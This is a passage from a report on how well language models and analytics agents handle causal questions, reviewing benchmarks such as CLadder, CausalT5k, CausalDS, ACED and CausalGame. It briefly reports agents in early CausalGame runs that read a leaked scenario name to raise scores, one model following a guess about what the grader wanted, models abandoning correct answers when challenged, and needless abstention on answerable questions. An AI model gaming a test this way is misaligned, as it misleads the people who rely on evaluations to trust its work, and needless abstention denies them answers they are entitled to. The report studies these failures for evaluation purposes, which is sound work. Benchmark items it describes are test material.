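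An estimate can also be right on average and wrong for the groups a manager cares about. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect for each trainee's combination of characteristics in the survey data that gave the right average. These estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data, and suggested that more than a quarter of the trainees had lost money by taking part. Removing people without counterparts brought the two sets of estimates closer. A company that had checked only the average effect of its calls would have little reason to trust an agent's claim about which customers to phone.

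### Using past experiments to predict new effects

Companies that have already run many experiments can also use recorded data to predict a campaign's effect. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) train a model to make this prediction from the campaign's features, using each past experiment as one training example. The features include budget, industry, click rate and "last-click" sales, which are purchases credited to the last ad a customer clicked.

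Last-click sales are badly confounded, and adjusting for them would be a mistake because they happen after the ad appears. They can still help predict the ad's effect, because the experiments show how last-click sales relate to it. This is consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, since the rung 2 information comes from the experiments.

The April 2026 version of the study uses 2,226 experiments at Meta. For campaigns outside the training data, the predictions explained 88% of the variation in extra actions per dollar, compared with 19% for last-click sales alone. Gordon and colleagues also simulated an advertiser who keeps a campaign only if its effect exceeds a threshold. Decisions based on the predictions differed from those based on the experiments in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for last-click sales. Decisions improved much less than accuracy because even a poor estimate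 is often on the right side of the threshold.

The method needs a lot of experiments. With 50, the predictions explained 37% of the variation, and with 400 they explained 72%. Their accuracy also depends on new campaigns resembling the old ones. The share explained was 72% for advertisers who were not in the training data. It fell by 25 percentage points for travel companies when the training data included none, and by 21 points for a year that the training data did not cover. A company with one sales team and three past experiments can't meet these conditions, but an advertising platform can, and Amazon already uses a version of the method.

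### Questions without an experimental benchmark

All of these comparisons come from settings where somebody could randomise. The Facebook sample is narrower still, covering only advertisers who chose to experiment and only experiments with at least a million users in the test group. Managers who want to know why a metric moved often ask about events that a company can't randomise, such as a rival's product launch or a price rise it has already imposed on every customer. Adjustment may be more or less accurate for those events, and no experiment will show which.

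The comparisons also provide little evidence about counterfactual questions, because the benchmark is an average effect, which doesn't show how many customers bought because of an ad and how many decided not to buy because of it. Simulated data can include the answers, because whoever writes the equations can calculate what each customer would have done.

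## Tests of language models on written causal questions

Researchers also use invented equations to test language models. They choose a structural causal model, compute the answer to a question about it, and turn the relevant facts into a short story. The language model reads the story and answers the question without querying a database or running code, so the test covers only one part of an analytics agent's work, reasoning from facts already gathered.

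### CLadder

The best-known test of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each item combines a causal graph, a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that puts the problem into words. The answer is always yes or no, and the questions cover all three rungs. Items in this style about the renewal calls might look like this:

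| Rung | Facts in the story | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Of the customers who got a call, 74% renewed. Of the others, 32% did. | Is a customer who got a call more likely to have renewed? | Yes |
| 2 | Usage affects both calls and renewals, and 24% of customers are heavy users. With a call, 100% of heavy users and 2% of light users renew. Without one, 70% and 31% do. | Would phoning everyone rather than no one raise the renewal rate? | No |
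| 3 | A customer renews if she is a heavy user or gets a call. One light user got a call and renewed. | Would she have renewed without the call? | No |

For the rung 2 item, the back-door formula gives a renewal rate of about 25% with calls and 40% without. A model that relied on the gap between 74% and 32% would answer yes, which would be a rung collapse.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the original program to generate 9,866 new items and gave them to models from different years. They also trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, on crude features of the text, such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words, and whether the first probability was larger than the second. Guessing would score about 50%.

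| | All items | Average effect of an action | Collider bias | Single-case counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 74.9% | 55.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7% | 99.6% | 58.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 69.7% | 93.4% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 100% | 48.6% |

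The best models now get close to full marks, but a classifier with no causal knowledge beats GPT-4 by 16 points. Many of the questions about average effects state the probability of the outcome with and without the action, then ask whether the action raises it. Comparing the two numbers gives the right answer, so a model that treats an association as a causal effect (a rung collapse) still gets full credit. The answers to the collider questions depend only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect".

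Clarke and colleagues suspect that recent models learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. When they removed the causal graph and the background from the items, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even without any probabilities, the models stayed well above chance. GPT-5.2 always got one item right, but nearly always got it wrong when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

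This is good evidence against treating a CLadder score as a measure of causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the newest models only match patterns. A model can often guess a missing graph from the probabilities in the story, since a renewal rate for each usage group strongly suggests that usage matters. The collider questions have the easiest shortcut, yet GPT-5.2 did little better than chance on them. On single-case counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 got 94% right. GPT-5.5 also scored 13 points higher overall with reasoning than without it, although its training data were the same.

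Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions with similar wording. Every OpenAI model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and the random forest scored 79.1%. They conclude that success on CLadder does not carry over to other tests. That may be right, but near-chance scores are strange for models that correctly answer nearly all of CLadder's single-case counterfactuals. CounterBench's instructions and answer key would be worth checking before anyone relies on this result.

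### CausalT5k and justified refusal

CLadder's items are meant to contain enough information for an answer, so they cannot test whether a model abstains when it should. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) does test this. Students wrote about 920 cases, language models produced variations on them, and a team of 40 reviewed the results and kept 5,147. The cases cover ten domains, including medicine, history and finance. Each gives a scenario of 150 to 300 words and a claim to judge. Some scenarios provide a sound basis for the claim, such as a randomised trial or a lottery. Others contain a trap, such as confounding, reverse causation, or a sample that includes only survivors.

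Geng and colleagues assign 688 cases to rung 1, 3,218 to rung 2 and 1,241 to rung 3, but they use the rungs loosely. One of their rung 1 claims is that striking a match caused it to light, but Pearl would put this claim on rung 3 because it is about the cause of a single event.

For the traps on rung 2, a model earns full credit for a refusal only if it names the threat to the claim, says what missing information would settle the matter, and declines to endorse the claim until it has that information. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also have more experience and train harder. A good answer would give a manager something to act on by pointing out the difference in experience and asking whether anyone had assigned the balls at random or compared players of similar skill. Saying only that more research is needed would not earn full credit.

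### Rung collapse as measured

To measure rung collapse, Geng and colleagues selected 1,360 rung 2 cases in which an association suggests a causal claim that the evidence does not support. A model shows rung collapse if it accepts the claim.

| Model | Year of release | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 7.7% |
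| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2024 | 1.5% |

The most recent of these models, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since, so the rates for current models may well be lower.

The low rates are also hard to interpret because the right answer is "no" in all 1,360 cases, so a model that rejected every causal claim would have a collapse rate of zero. Claude Haiku 3.5 showed this tendency on a separate set of 100 cases, where it rejected 96% of the bad claims but accepted only 40% of the good ones. In one case, it denied that striking a match had caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen was also necessary. A company that measured only rung collapse might choose an agent that rejects causal claims supported by the company's own randomised experiments.

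Claude Sonnet 3.5 also had an advantage because Geng and colleagues used it, along with GPT-4o, to vet the original cases. Some of the official answers are debatable. All six models attributed Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s to printing money to cover deficits. The answer key counts this as an error because the scenario includes no comparison with other policies, but most economic historians would probably give the same answer as the models. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history. Agreement on the official answers was 94% in the final round of review, so disputes over the key could account for most of the 3.7% collapse rate.

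Other parts of the test found much larger problems. On a different set of 1,000 rung 2 cases, five models identified the trap 77–91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they identified it and still gave an answer that ignored it. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote that national wealth explains why countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, then concluded that the evidence weakly supported a link. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made this mistake in 55% of the cases, although its collapse rate was only 1.5%. A designer who wants a low collapse rate therefore has to specify the cases and the scoring, because the same model can do very well or poorly depending on them.

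Geng and colleagues also challenged models after they had answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 96.7% of 304 cases before the challenge and 27.3% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 87.8% to 84.5%. An agent will often face similar pressure, for example from a sales director who is sure that the calls work.

### Executable counterfactuals

The rung 3 item about the renewal calls doesn't require the first step of a counterfactual calculation, which is to infer the background factors from what happened. The story states that the customer is a light user, so the model only has to change "call" to "no call" and apply the rule again. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that many earlier tests leave out the inference step and so overestimate how well models reason about counterfactuals.

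One of their word problems illustrates the step. Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the food and an undisclosed service fee per tray. The total is $353.88. The task is to work out what the total would have been for 11 trays.

1. **Infer the background fact.** Six trays cost 6 × $68 × 0.86 = $350.88 before the fee. The remaining $3.00 means that the fee is $0.50 per tray.
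2. **Alter the action.** Change six trays to 11 and keep the fee the same.
3. **Predict the result.** 11 × $68 × 0.86 + 11 × $0.50 = $648.78.

The comparison version of the problem states the fee, so the first step is unnecessary. If a model solves this version but not the original, its mistake was probably in inferring the fee.

Vashishtha and colleagues also test counterfactual reasoning, using short computer programs. The model sees the code, one input and the resulting output, but not the value of a hidden variable, and must work out what the output would have been for another input. Sometimes several hidden values fit the original output and lead to different answers, and the model must give all of those answers. This resembles reporting bounds when the records do not identify a single answer.

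Accuracy dropped by 25–40% when models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 had to infer the hidden value instead of reading it. With one hidden value, o4-mini found the exact set of answers for 74–90% of the programs, but with three it did so for only 42%. On the word problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93% to 69%. Both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 date from spring 2025, so newer models may do better.

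In their written reasoning, some models failed by assuming an arbitrary hidden value because the problem looked too complex, and others by splitting the problem into more and more cases without making progress. Vashishtha and colleagues also count trying every possible value as a failure. Exhaustive search is a poor strategy for a model that has to do all the arithmetic in words, but an analytics agent can run code, and a short program would do the search quickly and reliably.

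They then trained small Qwen models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tried problems itself and received a reward for an exactly correct answer. Both methods used only simple programs with if-else branches. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model then gave exactly the right set of answers:

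| Programs in the test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple if-else, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer if-else | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden values | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement learning also improved performance on the word problems, but fine-tuning did not. The model had apparently learned something more general than how to handle one kind of program, although 8.1% on while loops is still very low.

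All these problems include the equations, as code or prices. A company has no such equations for its customers, so even perfect reasoning about hidden values would usually yield only bounds on the answer.

### Does the hierarchy theorem confine language models to rung 1?

Some researchers think that no score on a written test could show real causal reasoning. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) argues that any system that learns only from observational data, including virtually all current language models, is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". He reasons that a language model learns by predicting text that people have already written, without changing anything in the world to see what happens, so it learns only associations. By the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, associations do not in general determine the effects of actions. Fokoué concludes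 that a model that answers a rung 2 question correctly must be drawing on regularities in its training text.

This argument switches variables partway through. Applied to the renewal calls, the theorem is about a table with columns for calls and renewals, and a model trained only on this table could not determine the effect of the calls. But a language model learns from sentences, and one of those sentences might report that a company tossed a coin to decide whom to phone and that renewals fell by 15 points. That sentence reports the result of an intervention, even though the order of its words is an association.

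Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. In their example, a scientist can infer from measurements, with suitable assumptions, that higher altitude lowers temperature, while a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. Text is full of the causal assumptions the theorem requires, but some are false, and the theorem gives a model no way to tell which.

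A model can also learn from text how to discover causal relations by experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert who first experimented on each of five variables, then used the results to maximise one of them. Variable D never affected variable E in the training examples, but it did in the test, and the agent discovered this through its own experiments and used it. A language model trained only to predict text could also apply such strategies to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations. The theorem allows this because the learner ran its own experiments during the test, whereas an agent that can only read a database cannot.

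Zečević and colleagues nevertheless doubt that language models understand causation, and conjecture that a model that answers a causal question correctly is reciting a causal fact from its training text. Taken literally, this conjecture no longer fits the evidence. Vashishtha and colleagues generated their programs for the test, so no training text could have stated what each one would return for a different input, yet o4-mini usually worked it out. GPT-5.5 also did as well on CLadder stories that contradict common sense (95.2%) as on the others. It cannot have done this by reciting facts about the world, though it may have learned CLadder's patterns.

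The parrot view remains a useful warning about questions that do not supply the mechanism. A model asked whether one company's renewal calls work can draw on everything people have written about sales calls, but probably nobody has written about the calls at this company. Even correct general knowledge would not be enough. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that causal assumptions without the right observed distribution also leave rung 2 and rung 3 questions open. Suppose a model knew the correct graph and all four renewal rates in the rung 2 item. Phoning everyone rather than no one would lower the renewal rate by 15 points if 24% of customers were heavy users, but raise it by 18 points, from 62% to 80%, if 80% were. The model has to get the share of heavy users from the company's records.

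In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) prove that fine-tuning and prompting cannot reliably separate causal graphs whose descriptions are nearly identical. The proof assumes that training barely changes how the model represents text internally, so it does not cover language models in general. In one of their examples, the two graphs fit the same correlations, so no method could distinguish them using records alone. They propose having the language model answer narrow questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another, while an ordinary program tracks which graphs fit the answers.

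### From a written story to a company's records

A written item supplies much of what an agent would have to work out for itself. The rung 2 item about the renewal calls identifies the confounder and gives its share of customers and the renewal rate for each group. An agent would have to suspect that usage matters, find the right table, check that it holds the usage figures staff saw when they chose whom to phone, and decide what the manager means by "work". A mistake in any of these steps can make the answer wrong, even if the model does the final calculation correctly. Newer tests such as *CausalDS* (2026) therefore examine agents that analyse data.

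Models that are cautious about causation under academic questioning can also lose that caution when asked for practical advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that were newer than those Geng and colleagues tested. In each of six scenarios, a company's use of generative AI was correlated with some result, but the evidence was too weak to establish causation. When prompted for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgement and explained why in 91.7–100% of trials. When prompted for practical advice, they did so in only 6.7–18.3%. Among the practical prompts that requested a recommendation or a rationale, one response in 200 showed this caution.

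A one-sentence request to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the caution in 71.4–100% of cases. This suggests that the models could identify the problem but did not mention it unprompted. However, the request also implies that something is wrong. Caution was the right response in all six scenarios, so Okumura's experiment cannot show whether the same request would produce unwarranted caution about a well-run trial.

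A manager's question is much closer to Okumura's practical prompts than to an exam. A company that uses written cases to choose a model should therefore word them as its managers would, and include some causal claims that the evidence does support. It should also keep the cases private and check that a simple classifier cannot predict the answers from the wording. A model that misses a confounder named in the case is unlikely to find one that nobody has mentioned. Even if the model passes, the company still has to test whether the agent can find the confounder in the records.

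## Tests of agents that analyse data and run experiments

Testing whether an agent can find a confounder in a table requires data with a known causal answer. Company records rarely include one, so most tests again use invented equations. This time the agent must work from the data the equations produce, and in some tests it can also run experiments.

### Hidden equations behind a table

*CausalDS* bases its tests on 953 small invented worlds. For each one, a program builds a causal graph from common patterns, such as a confounder or an instrument, chooses equations for it and generates a table of data. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story that conveys every arrow in the graph. An automatic check sends the story back for revision if it omits or reverses an arrow. The agent receives the story and the table but not the equations, which the grading program uses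 to work out the right answers.

In one of these worlds, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation affects erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody has recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. An agent might have to estimate the average effect of irrigation on erosion, or list the variables it would be wrong to adjust for. Other questions range from forecasts, on rung 1, to the effect of a treatment on those who received it, which *CausalDS* places on rung 3.

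In many of the tables, the program deliberately replaces some variables with several noisy measurements and gives the true values for only 4–15% of the rows. This makes an effect harder to estimate but never changes whether it is identifiable, because the answer key treats every such variable as perfectly measured.

When an effect is not identifiable, the only correct answer is to abstain, and abstaining on an identifiable effect counts as a failure. Unlike CausalT5k's measure of rung collapse, this scoring penalises a model that abstains on every causal question.

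Twelve models took each of two exams three times, in a sealed environment where they could write and run code. The "realistic" exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based largely on published studies and earlier benchmarks. The "hard" exam has 200, with noisier data and more difficult graphs. The pass rate covers only questions with a discrete answer, such as yes, no or a plus sign, and questions that test abstention. The table shows eight of the models. Its last three columns are percentages of the cases in which the agent should have abstained or did abstain.

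| Model | Pass rate, realistic | Pass rate, hard | Failed to abstain, realistic | Failed to abstain, hard | Abstained needlessly, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% | 39.6% | 30.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 21.8% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% | 38.8% | 48.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% | 48.0% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
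| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 54.2% | 21.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 47.9% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% | 65.2% | 44.6% | 20.2% |

The realistic exam has only about 34 questions, so each one changes the pass rate by roughly three percentage points, and small differences mean little. Claude Fable 5.1 also lost marks on this exam because its provider's safety filter blocked some of the stories.

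All the models easily read the graph from the story. The realistic exam has 17 such tasks, which gave 612 answers across all models and runs. Of these, 606 matched the hidden graph exactly, and three of the other six were safety refusals. The stories mention every arrow, which makes the result less impressive.

### Claiming too much from an instrument

Most of the wrong answers came at the next step, when the agent had to decide whether the graph and the data were enough to identify the effect. Across both exams, models wrongly classified an effect as identifiable 796 times. In 745 of these cases, the graph contained an instrument or something that looked like one.

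In the irrigation story, for example, no adjustment will work because permeability is unrecorded. The subsidy is an instrument, but it identifies only the effect of irrigation on fields whose farmers irrigate because of the subsidy. The question was about all fields, so the right answer was that the effect is not identifiable. Most models answered that it could be identified by a method other than adjustment. Kimi K2.6 correctly worked out the difference between the two effects, then disregarded it because of a guess about what the grader wanted. Claude Opus 4.8 equated the two effects by assuming a linear relationship, which the story never mentions.

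As with the call list, an estimate of the effect on only those people whose treatment an instrument changes would mislead a manager who wants to phone every customer. The models have a partial defence, since economists routinely report this effect and sometimes call it simply "the effect".

The difficulty is fairly specific to instruments. On the hard exam's graphs built around an instrument, pass rates ranged from 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The exam includes another pattern in which the effect is never identifiable, and ten of the twelve models correctly abstained on more than 92% of those questions.

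Needless abstention was most common with front-door graphs. The models identified an unrecorded common cause and abstained without trying the front-door formula. Pass rates on these graphs in the hard exam ranged from 4% for Gemma 4 26B to 87% for GPT-6 Astra. The problem is somewhat smaller than these rates suggest, because they count needless abstentions as failures but leave out good numerical estimates.

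The models could have avoided both errors by using the ID algorithm to make the decision, since they nearly always had the graph. *CausalDS* uses software of this kind to produce its answer key.

### Estimates with too little doubt

When agents did estimate an effect, they often had to give a 95% interval, which should contain the true value 95 times out of 100. On both exams, every model's intervals contained it less often than that. In three-quarters of the misses, the point estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. One likely reason is that an agent reconstructs a variable from noisy measurements and then treats the reconstruction as exact, so its interval leaves out part of the error.

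GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on the hard exam but came fourth in the overall score, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mainly because of its intervals, which were its weakest point. A company that chose a model by its pass rate would not have noticed this weakness. If an agent reports that calls raise renewals by 4 points, give or take 1, a manager may well hire more callers. She might wait if the accurate range were −3 to 11 and the agent reported that instead.

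Some estimates also varied widely between runs. In one task, the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 produced 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. The cause was a lack of overlap between treated and untreated cases. Every case in the half of the data with the lowest confounder values had received the treatment, and no case in the top tenth had. An agent therefore had to extrapolate, and its answer depended on the shape of the curve it fitted. Six of the twelve models scored well in some runs of this task and very poorly in others. Counting the treated and untreated cases in the rows with true values would have revealed the problem.

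Noise in the data affected estimates more than it affected decisions about identifiability. On the hard exam, the typical error of an estimate grew about five- to fifteen-fold from the mildest noise to the most severe, while pass rates changed by less than 20 points and in no consistent direction.

### Comparing the rungs

If the hierarchy measured difficulty, scores should fall from rung 1 to rung 3. The next table gives the twelve models' average pass rate, calculated from the detailed results in *CausalDS*. The first results column covers identifiable questions that the agent answered, and the second covers cases where the effect was not identifiable or the agent abstained.

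| Exam | Rung | Agent answered an identifiable question | Effect not identifiable, or agent abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1 | 99% | No such cases |
| Realistic | 2 | 98% | 46% |
| Realistic | 3 | 92% | 69% |
| Hard | 2 | 98% | 63% |
| Hard | 3 | 76% | 68% |

On the realistic exam, scores in the first column fall 6 points from rung 2 to rung 3, but rung 2 scores fall 52 points from the first column to the second. In both exams, abstention was harder on rung 2 than on rung 3, the reverse of what the hierarchy would lead one to expect.

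The 76% is weak evidence that counterfactual questions are harder to answer, because the two rungs had different kinds of question. In the first column for the hard exam, an agent could answer the rung 2 questions from the story alone, but most of the rung 3 questions required it to work out the sign of an effect from noisy data. Numerical estimates allow a fairer comparison, since agents needed the data for them on both rungs. The typical error was higher on rung 3 than on rung 2 for six models, lower for five and the same for one.

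The overall score on the realistic exam, which includes numerical answers, was best on rung 3 and worst on rung 1. Rung 1 includes forecasts, and every model's forecasts had large errors, probably because the outcomes involve so much chance that even the best possible forecast can be far off.

None of this shows that agents can handle every question on rung 3. Most of the rung 3 estimates in *CausalDS* are effects on the treated, which Wu and Wang would place on rung 2, and the rest split an effect into direct and indirect parts. None of the questions is about how many customers a call would drive away, or whether one particular customer would have stayed. An experiment leaves these two questions open, and the tests don't check whether an agent can give honest bounds for the answers.

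### Questions from published studies

Invented worlds may be easier or harder than the ones researchers study. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) has 174 questions about 139 real datasets, taken from three textbooks and 73 research papers, most of them in political science. All the questions are about the effects of actions, so they are on rung 2. The agent has to specify the research design in a fixed format (including the estimand, treatment, outcome and variables to adjust for) and estimate the effect. Sawarni and colleagues score the two parts separately.

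GPT-5.3, an older model than most of those tested in *CausalDS*, chose the right type of design for 81% of the questions but got the whole specification right for only 38%.

| Design | Questions | Right type of design | Whole specification right | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences: compares changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
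| Regression discontinuity: compares cases just above and just below a cutoff | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Adjustment for recorded confounders | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| Instrument | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |

The remaining question concerned a randomised trial, and the model answered it correctly.

The 38% makes the model look worse than it was. For 28 of the 44 discontinuity questions, it labelled the effect at the cutoff a "local average treatment effect", while the answer key has "conditional average treatment effect". Many economists would accept the model's label. Another 24 errors came from a single textbook dataset about home visits to children, which the model misclassified as a randomised trial each time, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to 24 separate ones.

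Other errors were more serious. In 42 cases, the model left out variables it needed to adjust for. When asked how gender quotas in parliaments affect health spending, for example, it adjusted for nothing, while the reference solution adjusts for five country characteristics. In a study of how sisters influence men's views on gender roles, the reference solution uses the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, but the model used ordinary adjustment.

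Different estimands partly explain why the last example seems to contradict *CausalDS*, where models relied on instruments too much. One question in the benchmark of Sawarni and colleagues is about the effect of voting in one election on voting in the next "for the subgroup of individuals" whose turnout a mailing changed. An instrument is enough to estimate that effect. The irrigation question covered every field, so the subsidy alone could not answer it. An agent that always preferred or always avoided instruments would fail on one of these questions, so it has to check which population each question is about.

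Despite the faulty specifications, 83% of the model's estimates fell within the 95% interval of the reference solution, and only two of the 174 were clearly in the wrong direction. Many of the errors may therefore have done little harm. But Sawarni and colleagues would not have found the missing confounders if they had graded only the numbers, and the same faulty design may give worse estimates on new data. Some of the published results may also have been in the model's training data.

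The benchmark includes only papers with a clear and defensible design, so it contains no question on which the model should have abstained. A company's questions aren't screened this way.

### Finding a fault by experiment

In both of these tests, the agent analyses the data it is given. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets agents run their own experiments. In its ACED-REPAIR part, the output of a production system has dropped, and the agent must find out why and recommend a fix. The system may be a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, and has about 25 controls and 26 readings. The agent gets 15 experiments. In each, it either records 400 units as they are or sets some controls and observes 400 new units.

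Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses or hospitals doesn't help. They used the hidden equations to calculate how well each recommended fix would work. A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix they found. The agent must also explain the fault by naming a reading that tracks the hidden cause, listing the misleading correlations and stating whether each relevant control helps or harms.

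In one greenhouse world, the yield is about 690 grams per square metre a week. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are both correlated with yield, but the correlations come from a hidden difference between groups of plants planted at different times. If an agent cooled the plants or changed the moisture, the yield would not change.

The real fault is in the watering schedule. The plants get about 12.1 pulses of water a day, but the best rate is 25.6. The wrong rate prevents them from taking up micronutrients, which damages their leaves. The agent can observe the leaf damage but not the poor uptake. To find the fault, it has to change only the watering rate, see that yield rises as the rate goes up, and try higher rates until it gets close to 25.6, where the yield is about 1,040 grams. On these figures, a fix would need to yield roughly 1,005 grams to pass. Three treatments relieve the leaf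 damage without removing its cause, so an agent that settles for the first improvement may recommend one of those.

GPT-6 Astra produced both a working fix and a correct explanation in 43% of the 54 worlds in the main test, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. These are averages of three runs, which could differ widely. Sol's results were 43%, 22% and 31%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

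Because Chen and colleagues could evaluate every experiment as if it were the final recommendation, they were able to trace where agents got stuck. These are the shares of worlds in which four models reached each stage in their first run:

| Stage | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a relevant control by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% | 57% |
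| Also changed it in the direction that helps | 89% | 87% | 44% | 54% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| Also explained the fault correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 2% |

The two GPT-6 models usually found a control that mattered but failed to find the right setting or a second control that the first one needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often missed the relevant control or moved it the wrong way. In some worlds, the correlation in the records has the opposite sign to the causal effect, so the wrong direction looks right.

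Even the best model repaired only 6% of worlds in which the fault had two independent causes. Agents usually failed because they recommended a fix for only one cause. They did no better when a treatment helped one group and harmed another. A fall in renewals could easily involve both complications, for instance if a price rise drove away small accounts and an outage drove away large ones.

A simple script repaired 51% of the worlds, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which repaired 53%. The script records one batch of data, ranks all the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the most promising. It avoids rung collapse because it uses correlations only to choose what to test first and relies on experiments for the answer. It repaired no world with two independent causes or with groups that needed different treatment,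 and it did not explain the faults well.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. The script kept all its data in memory, while the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes, unless they wrote code to reopen the stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history of its work, it repaired 65% of the worlds, up from 50% in its first run. Designers can easily make this change, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained little or nothing from it.

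### Fixes without explanations

Only 55% of the working fixes in ACED-REPAIR came with a correct explanation. An agent could restore the greenhouse's yield and still wrongly name canopy temperature as one of the causes. This may not matter to a manager who only wants the yield back, but it would if she asked the agent why yield had fallen and then spent money on cooling.

In *CausalGame*, a benchmark from a different team, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between success and explanation. Thirty models had to design drones that would survive their missions. Each could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design. In one of the game's two families of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so the surviving drones tend to have damaged antennas. That damage seems to suggest making the antennas stronger,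 which would make the drones less likely to survive.

The best model's designs averaged a 68% survival rate, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs and 49% for the agents' starting design. Depending on the mode, only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. Other language models graded the reports and agreed only moderately on this part, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Still, the gap is in the same direction as in *ACED*.

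Some evidence also suggests that a correct explanation has practical value. Among designs that had kept 75–85% of drones alive during the trial batches, those whose reports identified the causal mechanism did 3 points better in the final test than in the trials, while the others did 4.5 points worse. Agents that understood the mechanism were presumably less likely to pick a design that had just been lucky. Few sessions fell into the first group, so this result needs confirmation.

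The two benchmarks differ on how reliably agents keep a good solution once they have found it. In *ACED*, agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. In *CausalGame*, agents in about 10% of sessions on the antenna problem found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. Batch size could explain some of the difference. An agent that divides its 200 drones evenly has only 20 per batch, so chance alone can easily shift the survival rate by 10 points. *ACED* uses 400 units, so a good result there is much harder to mistake for luck. A company that lets an agent run small experiments should expect it to abandon some good ideas because the results are noisy.

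In early runs of *CausalGame*, some agents also bypassed the experiments. The software for sending out drones revealed the name of the hidden scenario, and agents that used the name raised their survival rate by an average of 18.5 points. The researchers removed the name before collecting their main results. Anyone who tests an agent on a past company experiment should likewise check that the agent can't search any document containing the results.

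### Who works out what to compare

Some questions in ACED-QUERY, a second part of *ACED*, state the comparison the agent has to make, such as whether changing one named variable affects another. The agent can still collect data and run experiments, but it doesn't have to decide what to look for. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly with at least one way of organising the agent's work. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96–100% of them correctly, although it recommended a working fix in only 2% of the repair worlds.

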